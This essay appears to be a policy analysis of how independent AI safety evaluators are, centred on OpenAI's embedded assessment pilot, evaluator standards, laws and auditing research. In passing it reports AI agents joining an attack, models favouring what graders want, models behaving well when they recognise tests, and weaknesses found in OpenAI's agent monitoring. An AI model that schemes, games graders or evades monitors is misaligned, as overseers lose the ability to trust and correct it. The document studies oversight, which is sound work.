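The Goodfire project seems meant more to help OpenAI than to check it. In a description Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, but that doesn't make the project an independent opinion on whether OpenAI's models are safe. OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal.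 That suggests it wants to stay independent, but a company that has had one such offer from a client may hope for another.

Apollo has closer ties to OpenAI than METR or Transluce does. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists joint work with OpenAI, including stress tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming. One question in the new pilot is whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developers. If OpenAI has adopted methods that Apollo helped study, Apollo would partly be checking its own work. However, another joint project produced a result unflattering to OpenAI. It found that models can increasingly favor what they think their grader wants over what OpenAI's leadership says it wants.

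Apollo also sells Watcher, its monitoring software, and will judge whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch a scheming model. This conflict of interest could lead Apollo to judge OpenAI's in-house monitoring too harshly because it sells an alternative, or too leniently because it hopes to win a large customer. Apollo keeps its monitoring business in a separate team, which should help, but both teams belong to the same company. Apollo could reduce the conflict further by promising not to sell Watcher to OpenAI for a year or two after the assessment.

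### What the contracts allow

OpenAI's older contracts required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything, according to excerpts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The contracts also made their own terms confidential, so an evaluator who thought the terms were bad couldn't freely say what they were. Apollo and Transluce have publicly described their new terms, which are better in several ways.

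OpenAI still decides what the assessors can see. METR will set its own priorities, but only within a training run that OpenAI selected and the access the two have agreed on. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can request more access during the project and will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. This gives OpenAI more reason to grant reasonable requests, but it can still refuse them.

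OpenAI must also approve the Transluce employees who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is necessary when outsiders will see valuable secrets, but it gives OpenAI a say in who evaluates it. If OpenAI rejected a tough investigator, that person might have trouble proving that the decision had nothing to do with security.

**Redaction.** OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This is clearly better than a general right of approval. But as in the Hugging Face investigation, almost all the evidence is confidential, so OpenAI will usually have a legitimate reason for any cut it wants. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions, so readers can at least tell when a claim has lost its support.

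Transluce accepted a more serious restriction. It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, though it will have access to at least one. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. If Transluce found similar behavior in one, it would have to leave the finding out of the public report.

As with unpublished drug trials, the gap could make the public results too reassuring, because a company is more likely to hold back a model that behaves badly. OpenAI could reduce the problem by letting Transluce describe serious findings about internal models in general terms, without naming the model or revealing how it works.

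**Attestation.** Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it ("attestation" in the agreement). There is a good case for this rule, because an employee may be mistaken or out of date, and a company is likely to check a statement more carefully before formally confirming it. Anthropic, for instance, corrected an assurance about its training after METR asked for details.

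Suppose, though, that an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can confirm and publish this if it has the system's logs, but otherwise it needs OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but apparently could not report what the employee said. Readers would know that something was missing, but not whether it was trivial or alarming. Restricting Apollo's access to data therefore also gives OpenAI more control over which employee statements Apollo can report, because Apollo can confirm fewer facts for itself.

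Asking for attestation also reveals that someone has talked. According to NPR, Apollo has a list of approved contacts, and if anyone else at OpenAI approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI could often guess who had raised a problem, and employees have reason to be careful because it recently dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak with people who aren't on the list, but that doesn't help an employee who wants to raise a concern without managers knowing.

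**Disputes.** If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which it can also approach directly. The committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This protection is valuable because it stops OpenAI's staff from withholding results about internal models from the people who oversee them.

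Still, every stage of the appeal takes place inside OpenAI or the foundation linked to it. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that when state attorneys general approved OpenAI's restructuring, they required directors of the new corporation to consider only its mission, not stockholders' finances, in safety and security decisions. This duty might make an appeal fairer if it applies to appeals, but a dispute over whether a sentence reveals a trade secret may not count as a safety decision. An arbitrator both sides had agreed on in advance would be more convincing, much as the Health Effects Institute's board needed the approval of both the EPA and the car companies.

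**Conflicts and cooling-off periods.** OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, which are required waits between two roles, such as assessing a company and working for it. These rules best suit individual assessors, who might soften a report because they want a job at the company. They do much less to address bias when an evaluation organization wants more access next year, or when its client might buy it.

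**Delay before publication.** The same protocol provides for "responsible disclosure periods", which give OpenAI time to respond to a finding before the public sees it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its September principles for assessors, had asked for time to fix problems. A delay makes sense for security holes, since publishing a way around a monitoring system could help someone use it. There is less reason to delay a conclusion such as "the monitoring misses many agents", which an attacker would struggle to exploit.

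A delay in publication can change what readers take from a report, as an exercise at OpenAI last summer shows. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes how one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent July 21 to August 11 looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found several new ones. METR published its findings on October 22, ten weeks after the exercise ended. By then OpenAI had expanded the system and said it had patched every vulnerability METR had identified that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not checked this claim. Readers therefore learned about the weaknesses and the fixes at the same time, with independent evidence only for the weaknesses.

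Apollo and Transluce can both tell the public about the conditions they work under, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". This is probably the biggest improvement over the 2025 contracts. OpenAI can still influence an assessment through scope or access, but that influence is now easier to see. The main weakness is that a dataset won't appear on Transluce's list of declined requests if nobody mentions it to Transluce.

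### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI's program gives outsiders more than the usual API access, but their access is hard to describe as employee-like. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that standard. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access. She said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx is particularly concerned about the limits on interviews, because employees "help you find your blind spots".

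Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to quietly walk back. Korbak is in a dispute with the company, so he isn't neutral, but as METR's former contact there he would know which kinds of access mattered.

OpenAI replied that the program is a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. A spokesperson said OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce defends accepting the terms on similar grounds, saying that it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader access. Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad the program exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but should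 still hold Altman to what he said.

*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's work as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterized the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and that he was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" while discussions were continuing.

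If Meinke is right, Apollo can't do what it was brought in to do. It had planned to assess four claims:

- that training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers
- that strong tests do not bring out subversion
- that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them
- that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it

Examining one part of one model's training could disprove the first claim but couldn't confirm it, because the problem might be in another part. It would also reveal little about what models have done in internal use. In a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale similarly called the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

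Chen's reply leaves open the possibility that Apollo would have received more access later, so the two positions may be closer than they sound. But a four-month project leaves little time to wait for the data it needs. Apollo had also already said that the terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

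The dispute is decent evidence that Apollo's commercial ties and long relationship with OpenAI haven't silenced it. It also shows that the right to describe limits can lead to early disclosure, since the public heard about the problem within three weeks rather than in a footnote after the project had ended. But Chen's disappointment shows that speaking up can have consequences, and the other three assessors, who also depend on OpenAI for access, will have noticed it.

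### Better access and closer relationships

The case for embedding evaluators is that they can find problems that can't be found from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before release misses three kinds of problem: the model may already have caused harm inside the company, the main risk may lie in the company's controls, or the model may behave well because it recognizes the test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do the work, but its own record supports the argument. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated July 9, that found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack that same month.

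Apollo's finding may still be correct, since the older models might have joined the attack too. But Apollo compared Sol with recent OpenAI models, and had done much the same for GPT-5.5, and such comparisons can miss a gradual increase in scheming. If each new model were 10% more likely to scheme than the last, no single comparison would look alarming, but the rate would almost double after seven releases ($1.1^7 \approx 1.95$). There is no evidence that this has happened. Assessors who can study how behavior changes during training could help rule it out, especially if they measure each model against a fixed standard.

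The summer exercise on OpenAI's monitoring is better evidence that access helps. The two researchers could read OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen employees. They would have had little chance of finding weaknesses in an internal monitoring system by sending questions to a public model.

The drawback of embedding is that six people who spend four months in an office will get to know the staff whose work they are judging, and may start to share their assumptions about which risks are realistic. Apollo was already familiar with OpenAI before the pilot, since 12 of the 16 system-card assessments it lists concern OpenAI's models. The prospect of further work may matter even more. Transluce's six weeks end in January, so it will probably be writing its report while the details of the larger 2027 assessment are still being negotiated.

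A simple model helps show when this trade is worth making. Suppose evaluators estimate how often a model breaks its rules inside the company. If $s$ is the typical random error in one report and $b$ is a bias that all the reports share, the typical total error is

$$\sqrt{b^2+s^2}$$

For example, outsiders might have no bias but have to guess a lot, so that $s$ is 12 percentage points. Embedded assessors might have better data, with $s$ at 5 points, but be too lenient by 5 points because of familiarity. A single embedded report would then typically be off by about 7 points and a single outside report by 12, so the embedded report would be better despite its bias. But averaging reports reduces only the random errors. With nine reports of each kind, the typical error of the average would fall to 4 points for the outsiders and about 5.3 for the embedded assessors.

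These numbers are invented, and they probably understate outsiders' bias, since outsiders miss whatever happens before release. Because there are so few serious assessments, embedded access is likely to make findings more accurate for now. Embedded assessors' bias will matter more as their reports accumulate, particularly if the same few organizations write all of them.

OpenAI could test for this bias with fairly little effort. The four assessors are studying different questions, so none of them will check another's work. But METR and Apollo are both interested in how training shapes misbehavior. OpenAI could give them the same random sample of transcripts from METR's training run and ask each to judge it before seeing the other's answer. If OpenAI also gave the sample to a third team that had never worked inside the company, a consistent gap between that team's judgments and those of the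 two embedded teams would be the first direct measurement of how familiarity affects an AI evaluation.

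## Standards and laws on evaluator independence

OpenAI and its embedded assessors had to negotiate their own terms, and another developer could offer assessors worse terms. General rules could prevent this if developers had to follow them. Evaluators, researchers, developers and governments have published such rules since mid-2025. The evaluators' rules focus on freedom to judge and report, the developers' rules on confidentiality and test methods, and the laws mostly on what developers must tell the public.

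### AEF-1, the evaluators' standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluation organizations, published a voluntary standard called AEF-1 in 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, it bars payment that depends on an evaluation's results, lets evaluators choose their own methods and measures of success, and requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also requires developers to provide "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as quoted in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

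How much access is sufficient depends on the question being studied. If a developer refuses to share its monitoring records, an evaluator could still meet this requirement by studying only the public chatbot. The access rule therefore helps stop evaluators from claiming more than they could check, but it doesn't make a developer give access to the area that most needs checking. A standard for contracts between a developer and its evaluator also can't do much about how the developer chose that evaluator.

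SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, follows AEF-1 and adds practices of its own. Its published principles do not let developers redact results to hide poor performance or unfavorable findings. When SecureBio withholds something, it indicates whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. An evaluator that insists on such terms alone may lose work to a more flexible rival, so the terms will be easier to defend if most credible evaluators insist on them.

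### Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits, with independence rules that depend on how much confidence an audit is meant to provide.

| Level | What the audit relies on | Rough cost | Main independence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the company's own statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Disclosure of conflicts |
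| AAL-2 | Mostly evidence the auditors gather over months | $1 million or more | Cooling-off periods, revenue from several clients, disclosed contract terms |
| AAL-3 | Full access and monitoring over several years | Several million dollars a year | Payment from someone other than the audited company |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks designed to expose deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Several independently selected audit teams |

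The proposal recommends AAL-1, roughly the best of current practice, as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment begins soon.

The weakness of this arrangement is that it protects auditors least at AAL-1, where they rely most on what the company tells them. Central payment needs no new technology, so a fund could pay for a three-week test as easily as for a three-year audit. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research on other ways to pay auditors, with progress by the end of 2026, but their levels don't require outside payment until AAL-3.

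Limits on the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from one client would also be hard to apply, because there are few frontier developers. According to the proposal, other industries often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as the point where a client threatens its independence. An evaluator would need at least ten clients paying equal fees to stay within 10%, or seven to stay within 15%. The proposal suggests that AI may need a higher threshold, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of client.

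One of its better ideas is that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as financial auditors can. If a developer won't show whether its monitoring was running in July, auditors would ordinarily report that they couldn't check. Under this rule, they could count the refusal against the company's safety claim, so the developer would have less to gain from hiding bad evidence.

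The proposal is not binding. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who could benefit if demand for audits grows, although its stricter rules would also constrain their organizations.

### Developers' guidance

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices that its members use or have considered, and says it is not a standard. It describes independent judgment as valuable but leaves funding and the sharing of findings to future work. It also says that a developer's own employees can carry out an "open-ended assessment" if they are sufficiently independent of the internal testing teams. Brundage and colleagues, however, consider internal auditors too dependent to provide credible assurance. The disagreement matters because a company could describe both internal and external assessments as independent.

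OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money, computing credits or both, and that payment never depends on the results. This matches AEF-1's rule, but an assessor who expects to be hired again still has a reason to please the client.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is mainly about test design. OpenAI asks evaluators to report the tools, the computing budget and their checks for cheating or deliberate underperformance. In one of the playbook's examples, AISI raised a hacking test's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI says a score that is still rising with the budget should count only as a lower bound on the model's ability. Following this advice would make it harder to understate dangerous abilities.

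The playbook also recommends OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, as one way to give different companies' models the same tools in a comparison. That could favor OpenAI's models if the company has trained them to work well with Codex. Evaluators could reduce this risk by repeating the comparison with another company's software. The playbook has no rules on who chooses evaluators, who pays them or how they handle conflicts of interest.

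OpenAI's September 2026 principles do mention evaluators' independence. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей*, lists seven principles:

- a scope agreed in advance, with recorded safety claims
- access in proportion to the task, within limits set by intellectual property
- transparent methods
- proven expertise and independence
- confidentiality
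- practical recommendations
- responsible publication

Constantin reports that OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, along with the risks and conditions it covers and its assumptions and limits. If the claim were recorded before the assessment, OpenAI couldn't replace it unnoticed with an easier one, much as a drug trial's primary outcome is set in advance. But outsiders could check whether the claim had changed only if OpenAI published it before the results were known.

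Governments have also published guidance, but much of it concerns measurement. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, issued a best-practice document for outside evaluators. According to AISI, a Canadian government institute argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods, except for details that could help someone cause harm.

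### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but doesn't require outsiders to take part. That requirement appears in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

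Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must bring in qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator after an early search. The Code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. It is unclear how large a fee would create financial dependence, and the company still chooses the evaluator.

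The Code calls for "appropriate" access, information and time but doesn't specify what that means in practice, as Charnock and colleagues point out. They propose three levels of access, from sending the model questions to examining and retraining it. They also note that AISI and Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the Code's wording, a company could treat that as appropriate unless a regulator disagreed.

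The Code has stronger rules on publication. Companies must give the EU's AI Office any available reports by their outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. When researchers test a model after release, companies' disclosure policies generally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. For comparison, METR's report on OpenAI's monitoring appeared about 50 business days after the work ended, though that was a different kind of project.

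California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been binding since January 1, 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets and security, but developers must describe and justify them as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue.

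Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Later amendments brought it close to California's law. It requires faster reporting of serious incidents than California's law does and creates a state office to oversee developers, but it adds little on evaluators' independence. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

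In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said that OpenAI wanted Congress to pass national safety requirements and would support state bills in the meantime. Such requirements would make evaluators independent only if they also covered who chooses and pays the evaluators.

| Rules | Payment | Choice of evaluator | Access | Disclosure | Publication | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
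| AEF-1 | Can't depend on results | Left to the parties | Sufficient for the question | Conflicts of interest | No redactions to hide bad results, in SecureBio's version | Voluntary, 2025 |
| Brundage and colleagues | Outside source from AAL-3 | Independent selection at AAL-4 | Deeper at each level | Conflicts and contract terms | Redacted or summarized public report, full report for the board | Proposal, January 2026 |
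| Frontier Model Forum | Future work | Developer | Minimum necessary | Methods and limitations | Future work | Description of practice, August 2025 |
| OpenAI's guidance | Offered to all, whatever the result | Developer | Proportionate | Methods and test conditions | Time for fixes, and OpenAI may request redactions | Company policy, latest version September 2026 |
| EU Code | No financial dependence | Developer | "Appropriate" | Available reports go to the AI Office | Evaluators control their findings, within confidentiality limits | Voluntary code under a binding law, 2025 |
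| California's SB 53 | No rule | No rule | No rule | Extent of outside involvement | Developer publishes a summary | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No rule | No rule | No rule | Much like California's | Much like California's | Binding from January 2027 |

### Does disclosure work?

Nearly all these rules rely on disclosure, which could make evaluators more careful or help readers decide how much to trust them. Experiments in other fields give some reason to doubt both effects.

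Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a better look sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. In one version, the guessers learned that their adviser earned more from high guesses.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
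|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00. The gap between advice and guess grew from $3.35 to $6.02, so the guessers became more skeptical, but not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they felt freer to do so after giving a warning, or because they expected people to discount what they said.

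The advisers were playing a game with strangers and had no reputation to protect. An AI evaluator who exaggerates may lose the trust of other experts, so disclosure might not backfire in the same way. Disclosure can also discourage people from accepting conflicts. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to avoid it if they would have to disclose it. Evaluators can turn down a developer's money or shares, but they need access to its unreleased models, so disclosure is less likely to reduce that dependence.

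Readers' reactions to funding disclosures are mixed. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent doctors short summaries of trials of invented drugs, and 269 responded. The summaries varied randomly in the trial's quality and stated funder. Compared with government funding, industry funding roughly halved the odds that doctors would be more willing to prescribe a drug (odds ratio 0.52). If half of doctors would prescribe a drug after a government-funded trial, that ratio implies about 34% would after an industry-funded one.

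The doctors had good reason to be cautious, given the evidence of a sponsorship effect, but they marked down industry trials by a similar amount whether the methods were good or bad. If readers of AI evaluations do the same, disclosing a developer's involvement could reduce trust in a rigorous report as much as in a careless one, and evaluators would gain less from being rigorous.

Disclosing authors' conflicts of interest to peer reviewers made no detectable difference to their quality scores in a randomized trial at a medical journal. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) covered 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers. Reviewers who saw the conflict statements gave an average score of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from those who didn't. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.14, which rules out a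 large effect in either direction. Even when authors had conflicts to disclose, reviewers who saw the statements didn't give lower scores.

These reviewers had full papers and the doctors had only summaries, which could explain the different reactions. People may rely on a funding statement when they have little other information. A policymaker reading a system card is probably closer to the doctors' position, so disclosure might affect the policymaker's judgment, though perhaps crudely.

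All three experiments on advice and readers tested disclosures of financial interests. None tested a statement such as "the developer refused our request for the July logs," which is more useful because readers can see which conclusion to doubt. Disclosure also gives researchers the records they need to study bias, even if most readers ignore them.

### Lessons from financial auditing

Financial auditing, in which companies pay outside accountants to check their accounts, has long used cooling-off periods, rotation and limits on side services. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. After Enron collapsed, the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also required the lead audit partner to change every five years,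 and barred a firm from auditing a company if a member of the firm's audit team had taken a top financial job there within a year of working on the audit.

Rotating auditors could end a relationship that has grown too close, but the new auditor has to learn the client's business. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud was more likely during an auditor's first three years with a client, and found no increase after long relationships. Clients that change auditors may already be riskier, so inexperience may not explain the whole pattern.

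Italy provides better evidence because its law made companies change audit firms after nine years, even if both sides were happy. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that departing firms charged about 7% more than normal in their final year. New firms started with a discount of about 16% but later charged more than normal. The quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. That weaker period covers a third of a nine-year term, but it would cover an AI evaluator's whole term if evaluators changed every three years and took as long to learn a company's systems.

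Changing only the partner in charge preserves more knowledge of the client than changing audit firms. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that auditors in China corrected clients' draft accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. This suggests that partners are more careful when a colleague is about to check their work, and that the colleague notices things they missed. But *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021), which used data from the US audit regulator, found no sign that audit quality declined the longer a partner stayed, and little benefit from bringing in a new one.

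Rotating auditors also does little if the next one still needs to please the client, as happened under Gujarat's old three-year limit. For AI, changing the lead evaluator within an organization seems more practical than changing the organization, since so few organizations do this work.

**Cooling-off periods**

Some evidence suggests that job moves between auditors and clients can affect judgments. *Audit Quality and Executive Officers' Affiliations with CPA Firms* (Lennox, 2005) found that companies were more likely to receive clean audit opinions when their executives had ties to the audit firm. But *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no comparable harm to earnings quality from hiring former auditors.

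Evidence from credit rating agencies is clearer about timing. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Analysts who later took a job at a company they rated had inflated its ratings before they left, but not their ratings of other companies. However, *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that investment banks tended to hire more accurate analysts, so the prospect of a job in the industry can also encourage good work.

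These studies measure the effect of job moves and don't test waiting periods. A one-year wait probably helps less than its supporters hope, because an evaluator who expects to spend five years in a better-paid job at a developer would lose at most a fifth of the extra pay. A wait is more useful when developer staff become evaluators, because it keeps them from immediately judging work they helped to do.

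Selling consulting and other nonaudit services to a valuable audit client may make an auditor reluctant to upset the client, but it can also teach the auditor about the client's business. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought relatively more of these services from their auditors. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) found that this result depended heavily on how researchers measured manipulation.

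Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, studied companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no clear link between corrections and two auditor-provided services that Congress had restricted, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor made fewer corrections. These companies might have been more careful to begin with, so the study doesn't prove that tax work improved the audits.

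The evidence is therefore too mixed to show that a ban on side services would make AI evaluations much more accurate. There is still a good case for barring evaluators from selling software to the developers they evaluate, because the public loses little if those developers can buy it elsewhere. A ban on all joint research with developers would do more harm, since some of that research helps evaluators learn how to test models.

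### Safeguards the rules leave out

None of these rules requires the combination of random assignment and back-checks that worked in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues come closest, proposing independently selected teams at AAL-4 and an oversight body that can inspect audits, but developers can't be expected to reach AAL-4 soon. They also recommend preregistering evaluation plans, but don't pair this with a public list of every evaluation a developer commissions.

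California could add such a list to its existing law fairly easily. A developer would file the evaluator's name, the general subject and the start date before work begins, then record whether the evaluator finished and published. Sensitive details could stay confidential. Nobody would have to publish, but there would be a record of any evaluation that a developer ended after seeing a draft.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. Generally, no one else can impose an evaluator on an AI company. However, this power is meant for investigating compliance and systemic risks rather than for routine tests. The Commission could keep a pool of qualified experts, choose among them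 at random where possible, and have a second team repeat part of each evaluation.

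## The cases compared: channels of influence and safeguards

A rule about who pays evaluators does little if the developer still decides what they can see, so the table compares the ten cases channel by channel. "Measured" means researchers estimated how much the channel shifted findings. "Documented" means the interested party used its power over the channel, or evaluators said the channel affected their work, but the size of any effect is unknown. "Possible" means the channel was open but there is no public evidence of influence. "Absent" means rules or circumstances largely closed the channel.

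| Case | Choice of evaluator | Scope | Test design | Access and data | Working relationships | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored drug trials | Documented | Documented | Measured | Possible | Possible | Measured |
| Antidepressant trials in the FDA's files | Documented | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Measured |
| Gujarat's old audit system | Measured | Absent | Absent | Possible | Measured | Absent |
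| Health Effects Institute | Absent | Documented | Possible | Absent | Possible | Absent |
| Meta's 2020 election studies | Possible | Documented | Documented | Documented | Possible | Documented |
| FrontierMath | Documented | Possible | Measured, no clear effect | Possible | Possible | Documented |
| Chatbot Arena | Absent | Documented | Absent | Documented | Possible | Measured |
| METR's four-company pilot | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Documented | Documented |
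| METR's investigation inside OpenAI | Documented | Documented | Possible | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Documented | Documented | Possible | Documented | Possible | Documented |

Some of these labels are judgment calls. The two cells labeled "measured" for Gujarat share one estimate, because the reforms changed several things at once. Meta's changes to Facebook's feed could almost count as measured, since outside researchers estimated their effect on what users saw, but nobody estimated their effect on attitudes.

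Researchers have measured the effects of publication more than those of any other channel, but it isn't necessarily the most powerful one. They could measure them because they had something to compare the published results with, such as the FDA's files or a calculation of how well the luckiest of several identical models would score. Nobody has a similar list of the questions companies ruled out or the data they didn't hand over, so influence through scope and access could be small or very large.

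In the three cases that assess AI safety directly, nobody has measured any effects or fully closed any channel of influence. The safeguards with the best evidence, Gujarat's reforms and preregistration, don't help much with access. Neither would have helped METR obtain an OpenAI dataset that nobody had mentioned, and AI evaluators have nothing like the FDA's power to demand raw data.

### What plays the comparator's part in AI tests

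In AI tests, several different choices can play the part of a drug trial's weak rival or wrong dose.

One channel of influence is how evaluators obtain rival models' scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. In eight, developers reran the rival models under a single set-up, while in 22 they copied at least some of the rivals' scores from other reports. A copied score may come from a test with different prompts or a different computing budget, so the comparison can favor one model even if both scores are accurate.

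Human baselines can also shift a result. METR's time horizon depends on how quickly people do its tasks (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*). If METR timed experts who worked twice as fast, the same model would have a time horizon half as long.

Elicitation, meaning the prompts and tools used to draw out a model's abilities, can make scores too high or too low. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that most reported scores for embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, were above the median across a range of plausible prompts. This can happen without cheating if a developer reports results from the prompt that worked best during development. In a test of dangerous abilities, too little elicitation is usually the bigger worry. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for not testing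 models in Claude Code or Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools. If models work better in those tools, METR's estimates are too low, even if no developer intended that.

Evaluators must also choose which version of a model to test. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. A reader who confuses the two sets of results could badly misjudge the risk.

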